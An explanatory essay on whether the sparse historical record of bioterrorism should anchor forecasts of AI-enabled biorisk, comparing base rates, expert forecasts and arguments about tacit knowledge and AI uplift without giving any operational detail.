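# Should the historical record of bioterrorism constrain forecasts made in the age of AI?

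## The attack record and what the dispute is about

Bioterrorism is the use or threatened use of disease-causing organisms or biological toxins by people acting for a political, religious or other ideological cause rather than for a state. It has been rare. Researchers searching public sources back to 1900 have found a few dozen attacks and attempts. Most were crude, and none started an epidemic. The subject has drawn new attention since 2023 because AI systems can help people with laboratory work, and governments and AI companies want to know how much that increases the danger.

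Much of the disagreement is about the probability that a person or group outside any government will deliberately start an epidemic in the coming year. This has never happened, so forecasters cannot simply use its past frequency as their estimate.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the annual chance that attackers working alone or in groups of up to five will cause an epidemic, defined as a transmissible pathogen killing more than 10,000 people within three years. Without help from future AI systems, the central estimate is 0.15% a year, or about one epidemic every 670 years at a constant rate. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti multiplied estimates of how many people could make a suitable virus, how many of those would try, and how often an attempt would cause an epidemic, rather than counting past epidemics.

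Some researchers would rather not give a number yet. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate AI companies' danger thresholds into expected yearly harm. They did so for cyberattacks, using many assumptions, but judged the evidence on biology too thin. Withholding an estimate may well be right for a rule that auditors would have to enforce, but it is less useful to a company that must decide this month whether to release a model, because either choice assumes some view of the odds.

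### Plots, attacks and epidemics

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), compiled at the US National Defense University and revised until early 2001, lists cases from the twentieth century. Carus found 54 cases in which someone alleged that a terrorist group had an interest in biological agents, and could confirm 27. Thirteen of the 27 were threats or hoaxes, and six went no further than interest. In the other eight, the group acquired an agent. Five of those groups used it or tried to, and Carus could establish harm to people in only one case.

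For later years the main source is a database of plots and attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials, maintained by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* dates version 1.20 to 31 December 2024. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, reports 593 events between 1990 and 2024, including plots that were abandoned or that police broke up. About 130 of the events (some 22%) involved a biological agent, and in half of those the agent was a toxin. Only 284 of the 593 events were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those were biological. Every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin, which poisons the people exposed to it but does not spread from person to person.

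Binder adds that the attackers generally lack biological skills, and that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare and occurs only in crimes involving insiders. The two lists overlap in the 1990s, so adding their totals could count some incidents twice. Both lists rely on public sources, so they miss plots that never became public, and neither includes an epidemic.

Three cases come up in almost every discussion. In September 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious movement contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to keep local people from voting in a coming election. About 751 people fell ill and some 45 were hospitalized, but nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists and wanted to kill on a large scale. It also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin,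 though Carus found no evidence that it had produced either. The anthrax letters of 2001, which came too late for Carus's list, killed five people in the United States. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes them as still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

Anthrax and botulinum toxin do not spread from person to person, and food poisoning from a salad bar seldom spreads far beyond the people who ate there. So none of these attackers could have started an epidemic, however skilled they were. Some people in the twentieth century did want something like that. Carus lists R.I.S.E., whose two founders hoped to kill most of the human race so that mankind could start over, and there were allegations that Aum was interested in Ebola. But the record of "no epidemics" is based on very few known attempts to cause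 one.

This makes the zero hard to interpret. It could mean that attempts fail or that hardly anyone makes them. Righetti reports that the most common explanation is that the work is technically difficult and that people rarely try it, partly because of that difficulty. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that with so few attacks on record, it is very hard to say whether lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

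### Base rates, and when they go stale

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases or years, called the reference class. If the reference class is ideologically motivated biological attacks and attempts from 1990 to 2024, the base rate is 0.8 a year, or 28 in 35 years.

Forecasters who start from such a frequency, before they look at the details of the case, are taking what Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called the outside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Their example was a team in Israel, including Kahneman, that was writing a school course on decision making. Every member guessed that the work would take between a year and a half and two and a half years. One of them, a curriculum specialist, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he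 made his own guess but hadn't used it. The team took eight years to finish the course.

His memory was a good guide because his own team was working in much the same way as the teams before it. Statisticians call this condition stationarity, which means that the process producing the events stays the same over time, so old data can still be used to estimate the current rate. A change in the process is called a structural break, and data from before the break can no longer be used to estimate the rate after it. Railway planners faced one in the spring of 2020. They had years of accurate passenger counts for weekday mornings, but within weeks of the first lockdowns commuters had stopped travelling to work, and the counts were nearly worthless for predicting how many people would board a given train.

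The railways noticed the change at once because they count passengers every day. If an event has never happened, a forecaster sees zero cases before the underlying risk changes and, at least for a while, zero cases afterward.

Even leaving AI aside, the rate of plots and attacks has not been steady. Carus dated 19 of the 27 confirmed terrorist cases to the 1990s and saw growing interest in biological agents. Binder, who had more than two further decades of data and included chemical, radiological and nuclear plots, describes a rapid rise in the early 1990s and a general decline since about 2000. The last year with more than ten events was 2017. The peaks in attacks of all kinds are largely due to a few organisations: Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Because one group can raise the rate for several years, extrapolating from it is unreliable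 in either direction.

### Which past cases belong in the class

Forecasters can get very different base rates from the same sources, depending on which cases they include. Each yearly average below is a count divided by the number of years it covers.

| Reference class | Cases | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Biological plots and attacks at any stage, 1990–2024 (Binder) | about 130 | nearly 4 |
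| Biological attacks and attempted attacks, 1990–2024 (Binder) | 28 | 0.8 |
| Biological plots and attacks by individuals (Righetti, from a slightly smaller version of the database) | 48 | about 1.4 |
| Biological attacks and attempts with anything but a toxin, 2012–2024 (Binder) | 0 | 0 |
| Epidemics started by non-state attackers, since 1900 (Carus, Binder) | 0 | 0 |

The figure of nearly four a year measures how often people take an interest in such weapons and get far enough for somebody to report it. It does not directly answer the question about epidemics. The lone-actor class seems more relevant to the present worry, since people without an organisation behind them may have the most to gain from an AI adviser. But it excludes Aum's attempt at mass killing with biological agents, the best-resourced one known, because too many members worked on the weapons.

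The forecasting question covers any non-state attacker, whatever the motive, and motive doesn't affect how a virus spreads. Carus confirmed 56 criminal cases alongside the 27 terrorist ones. Criminals acquired and used an agent in 16 cases, compared with five for terrorists, so a forecaster who counts only terrorists leaves out about three quarters of the century's confirmed uses. In one criminal case, a Japanese physician allegedly infected colleagues and patients with typhoid, which can pass between people.

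That case fits poorly with the class that looks most relevant, attacks with transmissible agents. Righetti writes that terrorists have never successfully used an infectious pathogen. This is true only if "infectious" means able to spread readily from person to person, since the salmonella used in Oregon infected hundreds. If the class includes only agents that could sustain an epidemic, it is empty or nearly empty. To estimate a base rate for it, researchers have to judge who would have used such an agent if they could have obtained one. Rose Hadshar, whose analysis Righetti draws on, did this for the years 1970 to 2024. She found one strong candidate, Aum, and six doubtful ones, and counted them together as roughly two and a half cases, so the resulting base rate depends partly on her judgment.

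Forecasters also have to choose which years to count. Scientists have been able to order custom DNA sequences since the early 2000s, as Transformer notes, and many current fears concern viruses built from synthetic DNA. A forecaster could reasonably exclude earlier decades because the technology was different. The number of epidemics would still be zero, but over about 25 years instead of 125, which is much weaker evidence that the risk is low.

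Choices like these can change the answer to even a narrow question. Righetti needed to know what share of would-be attackers obtain the weapon they seek. The share is 20% (26 of 130) in the START database's biological cases and 57% (8 of 14) in Carus's terrorist cases, excluding threats and hoaxes. Righetti treats the higher figure as an overestimate, partly because successes are easier to observe than failures, but the same bias affects the lower figure.

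### One quantity in dispute

Forecasters can accept all these counts and still disagree about the risk of an attack next year. Some think the long absence of deliberate epidemics is the best evidence available and should anchor any estimate until there is good reason to think the world has changed. Others think AI changes who can attack, so the record describes conditions that are ending. A third group would still use the record to estimate how many people want to attack, but would use other evidence to estimate how many can.

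David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism, and answered that most people do not want to commit it. The case for anchoring forecasts to the historical record usually starts here, although Manheim himself finds some uses of AI in biology very worrying. The opposing case starts from the people who do want to commit terrorism, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does in an essay that Transformer quotes. He supposes that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and fears that with easy access to a means of killing millions "sooner or later one of them will do it". The intermediate position draws on both Manheim's point about motive and Amodei's concern about means.

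Suppose that next year either the process behind the past record still sets the rate of attacks, or AI has altered that process. The camps differ numerically in the probability *w* they give the first possibility, which leaves 1 − *w* for the second. Someone who anchors on the record puts *w* close to 1, and someone who thinks the record obsolete puts it much lower. People in the intermediate camp would set *w* twice, high for the wish to attack and low for the ability. Two forecasters could agree on every case in Carus and Binder, and on how dangerous the world would be under each possibility, and still publish probabilities many times apart because they chose a different *w*.

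## The case for anchoring forecasts on the record

People who set *w* close to 1 usually rely both on the fact that no terrorist has ever started an epidemic and on an explanation for it: few people want to start one, and nearly all of those people have lacked the skill or picked an easier weapon. Simple arithmetic shows why they need the explanation.

### How much a forecaster can infer from zero

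Suppose that each year has had the same chance, *r*, of a non-state attacker starting an epidemic. The chance of *T* years in a row without one is then (1 − *r*)^*T*. If *r* had been 20%, the chance of fifty such years would have been about 1 in 70,000, so a forecaster can safely reject 20%. At 6% the chance is about 1 in 20, the conventional cutoff for rejecting a rate, so 6% a year is the 95% upper bound after fifty years without an event.

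For any other period of length *T*, the bound is roughly 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 appears because e^−3 is about 5%. Doctors use the same rule for side effects. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the true risk of a stroke could still be as high as 1%.

To get a best guess rather than an upper bound from a count of zero, a forecaster has to assume something about which rates were plausible before looking at the data. Statisticians call that assumption a prior. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who wanted a starting point that would lead to the same conclusions whether someone described the risk as events per year or as years between events. For a count like this one, using his prior amounts to adding half an event to the record, so the estimate is 0.5/*T*.

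| Years without an event | 95% upper bound (3/*T*) | Jeffreys estimate (0.5/*T*) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% a year | 2% a year |
| 50 | 6% a year | 1% a year |
| 125 | 2.4% a year | 0.4% a year |

These limits are loose compared with current forecasts about AI. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about 2028. The median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. "Human-caused" is a wider category than non-state attack because it includes attacks by governments.

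If the chance of an epidemic were a constant 1% a year, there would be about a 60% chance of going fifty years without one. At the experts' higher figure of 1.5%, the chance would still be 47%, so the absence of an epidemic since the 1970s would not be surprising even if that figure had applied throughout. At Righetti's central estimate of 0.15%, for epidemics with over 10,000 deaths, the chance is 93%. Fifty years without an epidemic are therefore only about twice as probable under the low figure as under one ten times higher. The 1.5% is also a forecast for a world with AI systems that did not exist in the 1980s, so those years have even less bearing on it.

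The absence of an epidemic from the record, taken alone, also supports a higher forecast than the experts give. With fifty years of data, the Jeffreys estimate is 1% a year, more than three times the experts' baseline and nearly seven times Righetti's figure. To justify a lower number, forecasters need evidence about the earlier steps: how many people try, what weapons they choose and how often they succeed.

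### Why so few people try

Most people are too busy for terrorism, as Manheim told Transformer, and the few with the motive seldom have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon.

The behavior of people who already have the expertise provides some evidence for this. Transformer reports that American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and that more people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago. If skill were all that was missing, attacks should have become more common as the number of trained biologists grew, but they haven't. Binder's record includes no attacks since 2011 with agents that can spread, even though more people learned how to handle them during that period. Batalis made the same point to Transformer, saying that people who have the skills don't necessarily want to use them.

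A rough calculation gives an idea of how rare the combination must be. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials that an attack would require. If there had been that many for 25 years, they would have had 750,000 person-years in which to start an epidemic, and none did. By the rule of three, the chance that a particular one of them does so in a given year is at most about 1 in 250,000. Fewer people probably had the skills and access in the early years, which would raise this upper limit somewhat.

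But this is strong evidence only about trained biologists. Someone who finishes a doctorate in virology has spent years in institutions, among colleagues who might notice if something was wrong, and has a career to lose. Amodei is worried about people who have none of that. The good behaviour of trained biologists is a much weaker guide to what an isolated and angry person would do with the same abilities.

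### A poor weapon for most purposes

Someone who has decided to kill people can get and use guns or explosives more easily than a pathogen. Even among the non-state attackers in the START database, who had all chosen an unconventional weapon, only about one in ten used or tried to use a biological agent.

This was one of the main arguments for low estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk, and 89 "superforecasters", most of whom had earned the label through outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests. They worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and wrote down their best arguments, which Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarises. Many participants saw little strategic value in biological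 weapons for governments or anyone else, because attackers can't aim them, they are difficult and expensive to develop, and there are no earlier examples of them working well. One participant could not see why governments would use them on a mass scale when they had bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons. A small group doesn't have nuclear weapons as an alternative, but it has less money than a government to waste on a difficult project.

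The argument applies to attackers with a specific goal, such as killing a politician or frightening a city, but not to those who want to kill indiscriminately, because they don't mind that the weapon can't be aimed. Some XPT participants raised this exception, which would cover R.I.S.E. Whether it covers Aum is disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the cult as having sought the destruction of humanity, but David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, says this is false. The preference for simpler weapons is also hard to measure, because a person who considers a biological weapon and then buys a gun never appears in a database of biological plots.

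Most of the XPT forecasters started from a base rate of zero for non-state attacks, and Williams knows of no suspected case in which a non-state attacker killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Yet the median superforecaster expected one such attack by 2050, and the median biorisk expert expected two. The Jeffreys estimate from fifty years without such an attack would give only about 0.3 over the same period. So these forecasters, who were in many ways sympathetic to using the record, predicted several times more attacks than it implies.

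They expected far fewer very large attacks. The median superforecaster expected 0.038 non-state attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050, or roughly a 4% chance of one (0.14% a year). The median biorisk expert expected none. That zero is hard to take at face value, because the same experts gave a median probability of about 10% that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, compared with 4% among superforecasters. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts had in mind a route the tournament did not ask about.

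Most teams also expected technology to increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen. They disagreed about how hard it would be to make one deadly and transmissible enough for a large attack, and about whether anyone who had such a pathogen would use it successfully. Their low forecasts for large attacks were consistent with expecting wider access, because they doubted that it would lead to many attackers carrying one out.

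There are good reasons to treat these results with caution. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried than their field as a whole. Superforecasters have shown their skill mostly on questions that resolve soon, and nobody knows how well they can forecast as far ahead as 2050. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

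### Why attempts fail

The record of failed attempts is too short to give a useful success rate. Hadshar counts two and a half cases in 55 years. If one in ten such attempts caused an epidemic, the annual rate of epidemics would be about 0.45%; if one in a hundred did, it would be about 0.045%. Two or three failures are too few to show which is closer. People who think success is very unlikely therefore draw much of their evidence from government weapons programmes, which had more money and far more scientists.

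Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, has made the fullest version of this case. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that a programme can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. She explained in a podcast interview (Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*) that the Soviet Union staffed a new institute in the 1970s with some of its leading virologists. They took about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American scientists, who had nobody to learn from, told her they had needed about two decades.

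She attributes the delays to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire through practice and often can't put into words. A biologist may say that cells look "happy" without being able to tell a beginner what to look for. People learn such skills by working next to someone who has them, usually for months. In the interview she describes a researcher from Belgium who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one routine procedure. He mastered it there but could not repeat it after he went home. His colleagues suspected a difference in the water, but they weren't sure.

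Some of this knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. The main example in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that received samples of an anthrax weapon and extensive written instructions from the institute that had designed it. The factory still took five years to achieve production, and its staff could not close the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. Secret groups face a further obstacle because they keep their members apart to avoid discovery, which prevents the members from learning from each other.

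Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the same obstacles will limit what AI can do for an attacker. A chatbot's instructions are still written instructions, and a beginner can't tell which of them are wrong. Even if they were all correct, someone with experience would need to adapt them to local conditions. She also points out that analysts have expected each new technology since the 1980s to make expertise unnecessary.

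Her history is good evidence that written information was not enough for earlier programmes, but it is less clear how far that evidence applies to this forecast. The Soviet and American programmes wanted weapons that an army could produce in quantity and use on command, and someone who only wanted to start an epidemic would face different problems. The scientists in her history also learned from human teachers or from their own mistakes. None of them had a system that could answer questions at each step, so we can't tell from the years they needed how much such a system would help. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that written information from present systems can be enough, and an 80,000 Hours interview with the researcher Richard Moulange has a chapter called "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier".

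Peppin and colleagues made a similar argument when they reviewed the published research in December 2024. An attack requires an intention, an idea, a working biological agent and a successful release, but nearly all the studies of chatbots had looked only at finding information and making plans. One had students use chatbots without comparing them with students who had only the internet. Two larger studies, with 45 and 100 participants, did make that comparison and found no statistically significant benefit from chatbots. The reviewers concluded that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk, and that researchers should study the whole chain from intention to harm.

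The verdict on risk is now nearly two years old and concerns much weaker models. It also rested on thin evidence. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and the reviewers themselves called the research nascent and often speculative. The advice to study the whole chain has held up better, but it does not automatically favour low forecasts. A long chain makes success unlikely, but small improvements at every stage can greatly raise the overall chance. If an attack has five stages and a group has a 50% chance of getting through each, its overall chance is about 3%. If a new tool raised the chance at every stage to 70%, the overall chance would be about 17%, more than five times higher. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that AI helps with very few of the stages.

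### Who has to prove what

Another argument for anchoring on the record is that it is easy to write a convincing account of how a new technology leads to disaster, but much harder to check one. Checking is especially hard for bioterrorism because no responsible researcher can test the whole sequence of events. A forecaster who accepts every plausible account will therefore predict far too many disasters. On this view, the historical frequency should be the default, and anyone who departs from it should supply the evidence.

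In an interview soon after the anthrax letters, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said that of course it was easy. When she asked him to go through the stages in order, he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, or a kind of specialist they would need, at each one. By the end he had decided that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. Despite their direct experience, these scientists were too confident at first because they had skipped the steps.

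Thorstad writes that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence," and he places the burden of proof on Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. Such a catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Ord argues that as biotechnology spreads, the people with access to it become more likely to include someone who wants to use it for mass destruction. He then asks what will happen when a group like Aum gains the ability to create a pandemic. Thorstad replies that a question is not an argument. He says Ord would have to show that the technology will soon give such people the means to cause an existential catastrophe, and he thinks Ord offers only facts that sceptics already accept.

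He also says that Ord is arguing against a sceptical expert consensus, but this part of his case is weaker. The sceptics he quotes are a few research groups and one weapons expert. The biorisk experts in the XPT gave a median of 1% for human extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100, which is within a factor of about three of Ord's figure. However, only seven of them answered the final survey, and they were hardly a typical sample. The superforecasters gave 0.01%, a hundredth of the experts' figure.

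In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) apply the argument to government policy. Both have long worked on chemical and biological weapons issues for the United States. They accept that worries about AI and biology may be valid, but they don't want a hypothetical danger to displace existing ones until there is a threat assessment that goes beyond a proof of concept. They point out that money and attention are limited, and that Russia is using a chemical weapon in Ukraine now. They want historical data to be central to such decisions. That will be difficult if the record isn't kept up. The US government ended its funding for START's database in 2024, and the team still collects data but can no longer afford to maintain the database.

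Forecasts that claim more should require more evidence. Ord's figure concerns the end of humanity or something close to it, and a long history of small and failed attacks is a reasonable ground for demanding strong evidence. A 1.5% annual chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is a far more modest claim. People who make that forecast still have to defend it, but it is well below the 6% upper bound from fifty years without such an epidemic, so the count alone gives no reason to call it extraordinary.

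A more basic objection to putting the whole burden of proof on one side is that anchoring on the record also requires assumptions. The XPT forecasters could not agree on what the record was. Some wanted to count only confirmed, successful uses of biological weapons, while others would have included attempts, suspected uses, or cases in which someone would have used a weapon if they could have obtained one. Most chose the narrowest definition, which is how they arrived at zero. Treating 1985 and 2027 as members of one reference class is a similar choice, because it assumes that nothing in between changed the rate enough to matter. The other side denies this, and counting the cases again will not settle it. People who anchor on the record therefore need evidence too. They have a fair amount on motive, but nearly all their evidence on skill comes from people who had to learn without AI, and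 they have to explain why those people belong in the same class as someone who starts next year.

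## The case that AI makes the record a poor guide

People who think the record is going out of date can agree that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. They disagree about what the absence of epidemics measures. For a non-state attack to cause one, somebody has to be able to carry it out, has to want to, and has to succeed. The expected number of such epidemics in a year is therefore roughly

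*N* × *p* × *s*

where *N* is the number of people able to make and release a suitable pathogen, *p* is the intent rate (the share of those people who would try in a given year), and *s* is the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic.

Fifty years without an epidemic put an upper limit on this product, but only for the values the three factors had during those years. Suppose that *N* was 30,000, *p* was one in a million and *s* was 5%. These round numbers are made up, but they multiply to 0.15% a year, which matches Righetti's central estimate from a far more careful breakdown. If AI then raised the number of able people to 300,000 and nothing else changed, the rate would rise to 1.5% without anyone becoming more violent or any entry in the databases being wrong.

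Manheim may still be right that few people want to commit terrorism, but a small *p* keeps the risk low only if *N* is also fairly small.

### The same problem in economics

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to predict the effects of their policies. In earlier data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster. Lucas objected that such patterns depend on what people expect. A firm that sees its prices rise unexpectedly may take this for strong demand and hire more workers. If the government keeps inflation high on purpose, the firm learns to expect it, its workers ask for higher wages to match, and the firm no longer has a reason to hire more. The earlier data were accurate, but they described how people behaved under the old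 policy.

According to the Lucas critique in economics, a pattern in past data may not hold once the conditions behind it change. Economists often illustrate this with Fort Knox, where the United States keeps much of its gold. Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, but an accountant who concluded that the guards were a waste of money would be relying on a robbery rate that depends on having guards. If the difficulty of biology has prevented deliberate epidemics in the same way, a forecaster can't use their absence from the record to predict what would happen once the work became easy.

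The critique also applies to the simple product, which holds *p* fixed while *N* rises. Lucas was writing about people who change their behaviour when their circumstances change. Violent people chose guns and bombs when pathogens were out of reach, and some of them might choose a pathogen if one were within reach. Economists responded to Lucas by building models on things that a new policy was less likely to alter, such as people's tastes and the available technology. The nearest equivalent here would be the number of people who want mass death for its own sake. The attack record instead measures how many people sought a biological weapon when they had good reason to expect failure.

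### Who would gain the skill

The product treats all able people alike. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that the newly able would be a different sort of person. He starts from the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning, about 25 years earlier, that new technologies would give individuals and small groups destructive power that had once required large programmes. Killing on that scale takes both motive and ability, and Amodei suspects that people with one are less likely to have the other. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably not a biological attack.

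Amodei names some exceptions: Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years; Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters; and Aum Shinrikyo. None of them used a contagious agent, and he attributes this to a lack of ability even among people like these. That explanation is a guess for Kaczynski and Ivins, because he offers no evidence that either wanted to start an epidemic. Aum is the better example. One of its members, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University, and Amodei says that even he lacked the expertise and resources to succeed.

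An AI system could break this correlation by supplying the skill to people who have only the motive. Amodei worries less about facts that a model might reveal than about interactive help over weeks or months. He compares this help to technical support talking a customer through a computer problem step by step. It also directly addresses Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that a beginner can't tell which written instructions are wrong, since the beginner could describe what went wrong and ask the model about it.

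The table below describes an invented population of one billion adults. None of its numbers is an estimate.

| Invented numbers | Has the skill | Lacks the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to cause mass death | 1 | 50,000 |
| Does not want to | 99,999 | 999,850,000 |

Only one person has both the skill and the motive. That person might fall ill, go to prison or change their mind, so fifty years could easily pass without an attack. If a new tool then gives the skill to 1% of the people who lack it, whatever their motives, the number of skilled people grows about a hundredfold, from 100,000 to roughly 10 million. The number with both skill and motive grows from 1 to 501.

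A forecaster who assumed that the newcomers were as peaceful as the trained biologists would expect about a hundred dangerous people, a fifth of the true number, because the unskilled in this population are five times as likely to want mass death. The rest of the increase comes from the number of newcomers and would happen even if skill and motive were unrelated. So the correlation between skill and motive matters less to the size of the danger than Amodei suggests in his essay, and more to what anyone can learn from the past. However long the record, it could not show how many of the 50,000 would have acted if they had had the means.

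The example assumes that AI gives the skill to people at random, which favors Amodei's argument. In reality, AI would probably first help people who were already close to having it. Amodei himself thought that models were nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process. An engineer, like a biologist, has a career to lose. The first newcomers may therefore resemble trained biologists more than a disturbed loner, and the correlation would weaken gradually as the required level of education fell.

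There is also evidence against the correlation itself. In CTC Sentinel (2026), national security analyst Peter Bergen describes his 2006 study with Swati Pandey of 79 jihadist terrorists behind five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and most of those had studied scientific or technical subjects. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog later examined 335 terrorists of various ideologies and found that engineering was by far the most popular subject among those who had attended university.

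Amodei replies that this is to be expected if a successful attack is difficult, because nearly everyone who succeeds will be capable, even if capable people are rare among those with the motive. That explains Bergen's sample well, since it consists of people who carried out major attacks, but it is less clear that it explains what Gambetta and Hertog found. Bergen worries about how often terrorists are educated, because educated young men are the recruits most likely to understand AI and synthetic biology. If he is right, AI would matter most to a fairly small number of organised and technically trained militants, and Amodei's large population of angry amateurs would matter less.

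### What others think has changed

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, makes an earlier and blunter version of the argument. It argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and technology to make the pathogen. It puts that number at 30,000 and says AI assistants could raise it, and therefore the risk, by orders of magnitude. It also attributes part of the change to the falling price of made-to-order DNA, which was halving about every 15 months.

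It is a strong assumption that risk rises in proportion to the number of people able to carry out an attack, because it requires the newcomers to have the same intent rate and the same chance of success as the existing 30,000. Amodei gives a reason to expect a higher intent rate among the newcomers, but a novice with a chatbot is presumably much less likely to succeed than a professional virologist. If AI made a hundred times as many people nominally able, and the newcomers had the same intent rate but succeeded a hundredth as often, the risk would only about double.

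In a report published by the American research organisation RAND in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey think the important change is in how people can acquire practical skill. They focus on the tacit knowledge on which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case depends. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on the report, explains that they break such knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could give useful guidance on each. On their definition, a skill is no longer tacit once someone puts it into words. They conclude that developers should stop treating tacit knowledge as a reliable barrier, and that AI enlarges the pool of people who could do complicated biological work.

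Brent and McKelvey's main human example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011 without any scientific training. He relied heavily on what he found online, but also had to choose between alternatives and solve unexpected problems. They consider what he did more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses. If they are right, a determined amateur can teach himself more than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of weapons scientists suggests.

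But Breivik taught himself more than a decade before capable chatbots existed. If written information and persistence were already enough in 2011, something other than lack of skill must have prevented deliberate epidemics in the years that followed, such as a shortage of people who wanted to cause one. In that case, the example weakens the idea that AI will remove the main obstacle. Brent and McKelvey could answer that very few people are as persistent as Breivik, and that AI reduces the persistence an attacker needs. That is plausible, but a single success can't establish it, because nobody knows how many others tried to teach themselves something similar and gave up. Their other evidence comes from dialogues with three models released in 2024. They judged the models' guidance accurate, but the dialogues don't show what a beginner could do with it.

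An earlier version of their report, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025), also criticised safety tests for overlooking the help AI gives to people who are already skilled. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about such people than about novices. This affects how much of the record a forecaster should discard. If AI mainly helps trained virologists, then *s* rises while *N* stays much the same, and their past restraint is still good evidence about *p*.

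### How large a change

None of these arguments shows how large the increase is. Amodei says that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be giving substantial help in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. If this carried over in full to real attacks and tripled *s*, Righetti's 0.15% a year would become 0.45%, or about one epidemic every 220 years. That would be a serious structural break, but there would still be about an 80% chance of going fifty years without an epidemic.

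Amodei replies that even if the motive is extremely rare, it only has to lead to an attack once. He would bet against an immediate attack once the ability is widespread, but thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and a few years. Whether he is right depends on how likely each person with the ability is to cause an epidemic, which nobody has measured. If a million people had the ability and each had a one in ten million chance of causing an epidemic in a given year, the total would be about 10% a year. If each had a one in a billion chance, the total would be 0.1% a year, and an attack would still come "sooner or later", but the expected wait would be a thousand years.

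He also argues that society should take precautions even if the probability is low, because millions could die. This is a good reason for precautions, but it doesn't help a forecaster estimate the probability.

### Whether skill is what stops people

Doubling the number of people with the skill would double the risk only if the newly skilled already had everything else an attack requires. *N* in the product counts only people who also have materials, equipment and somewhere to work. If ten million people gained the expertise but only 40,000 had access to a suitable laboratory, *N* could not exceed 40,000 until access widened. This is one reason why Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to study the whole chain.

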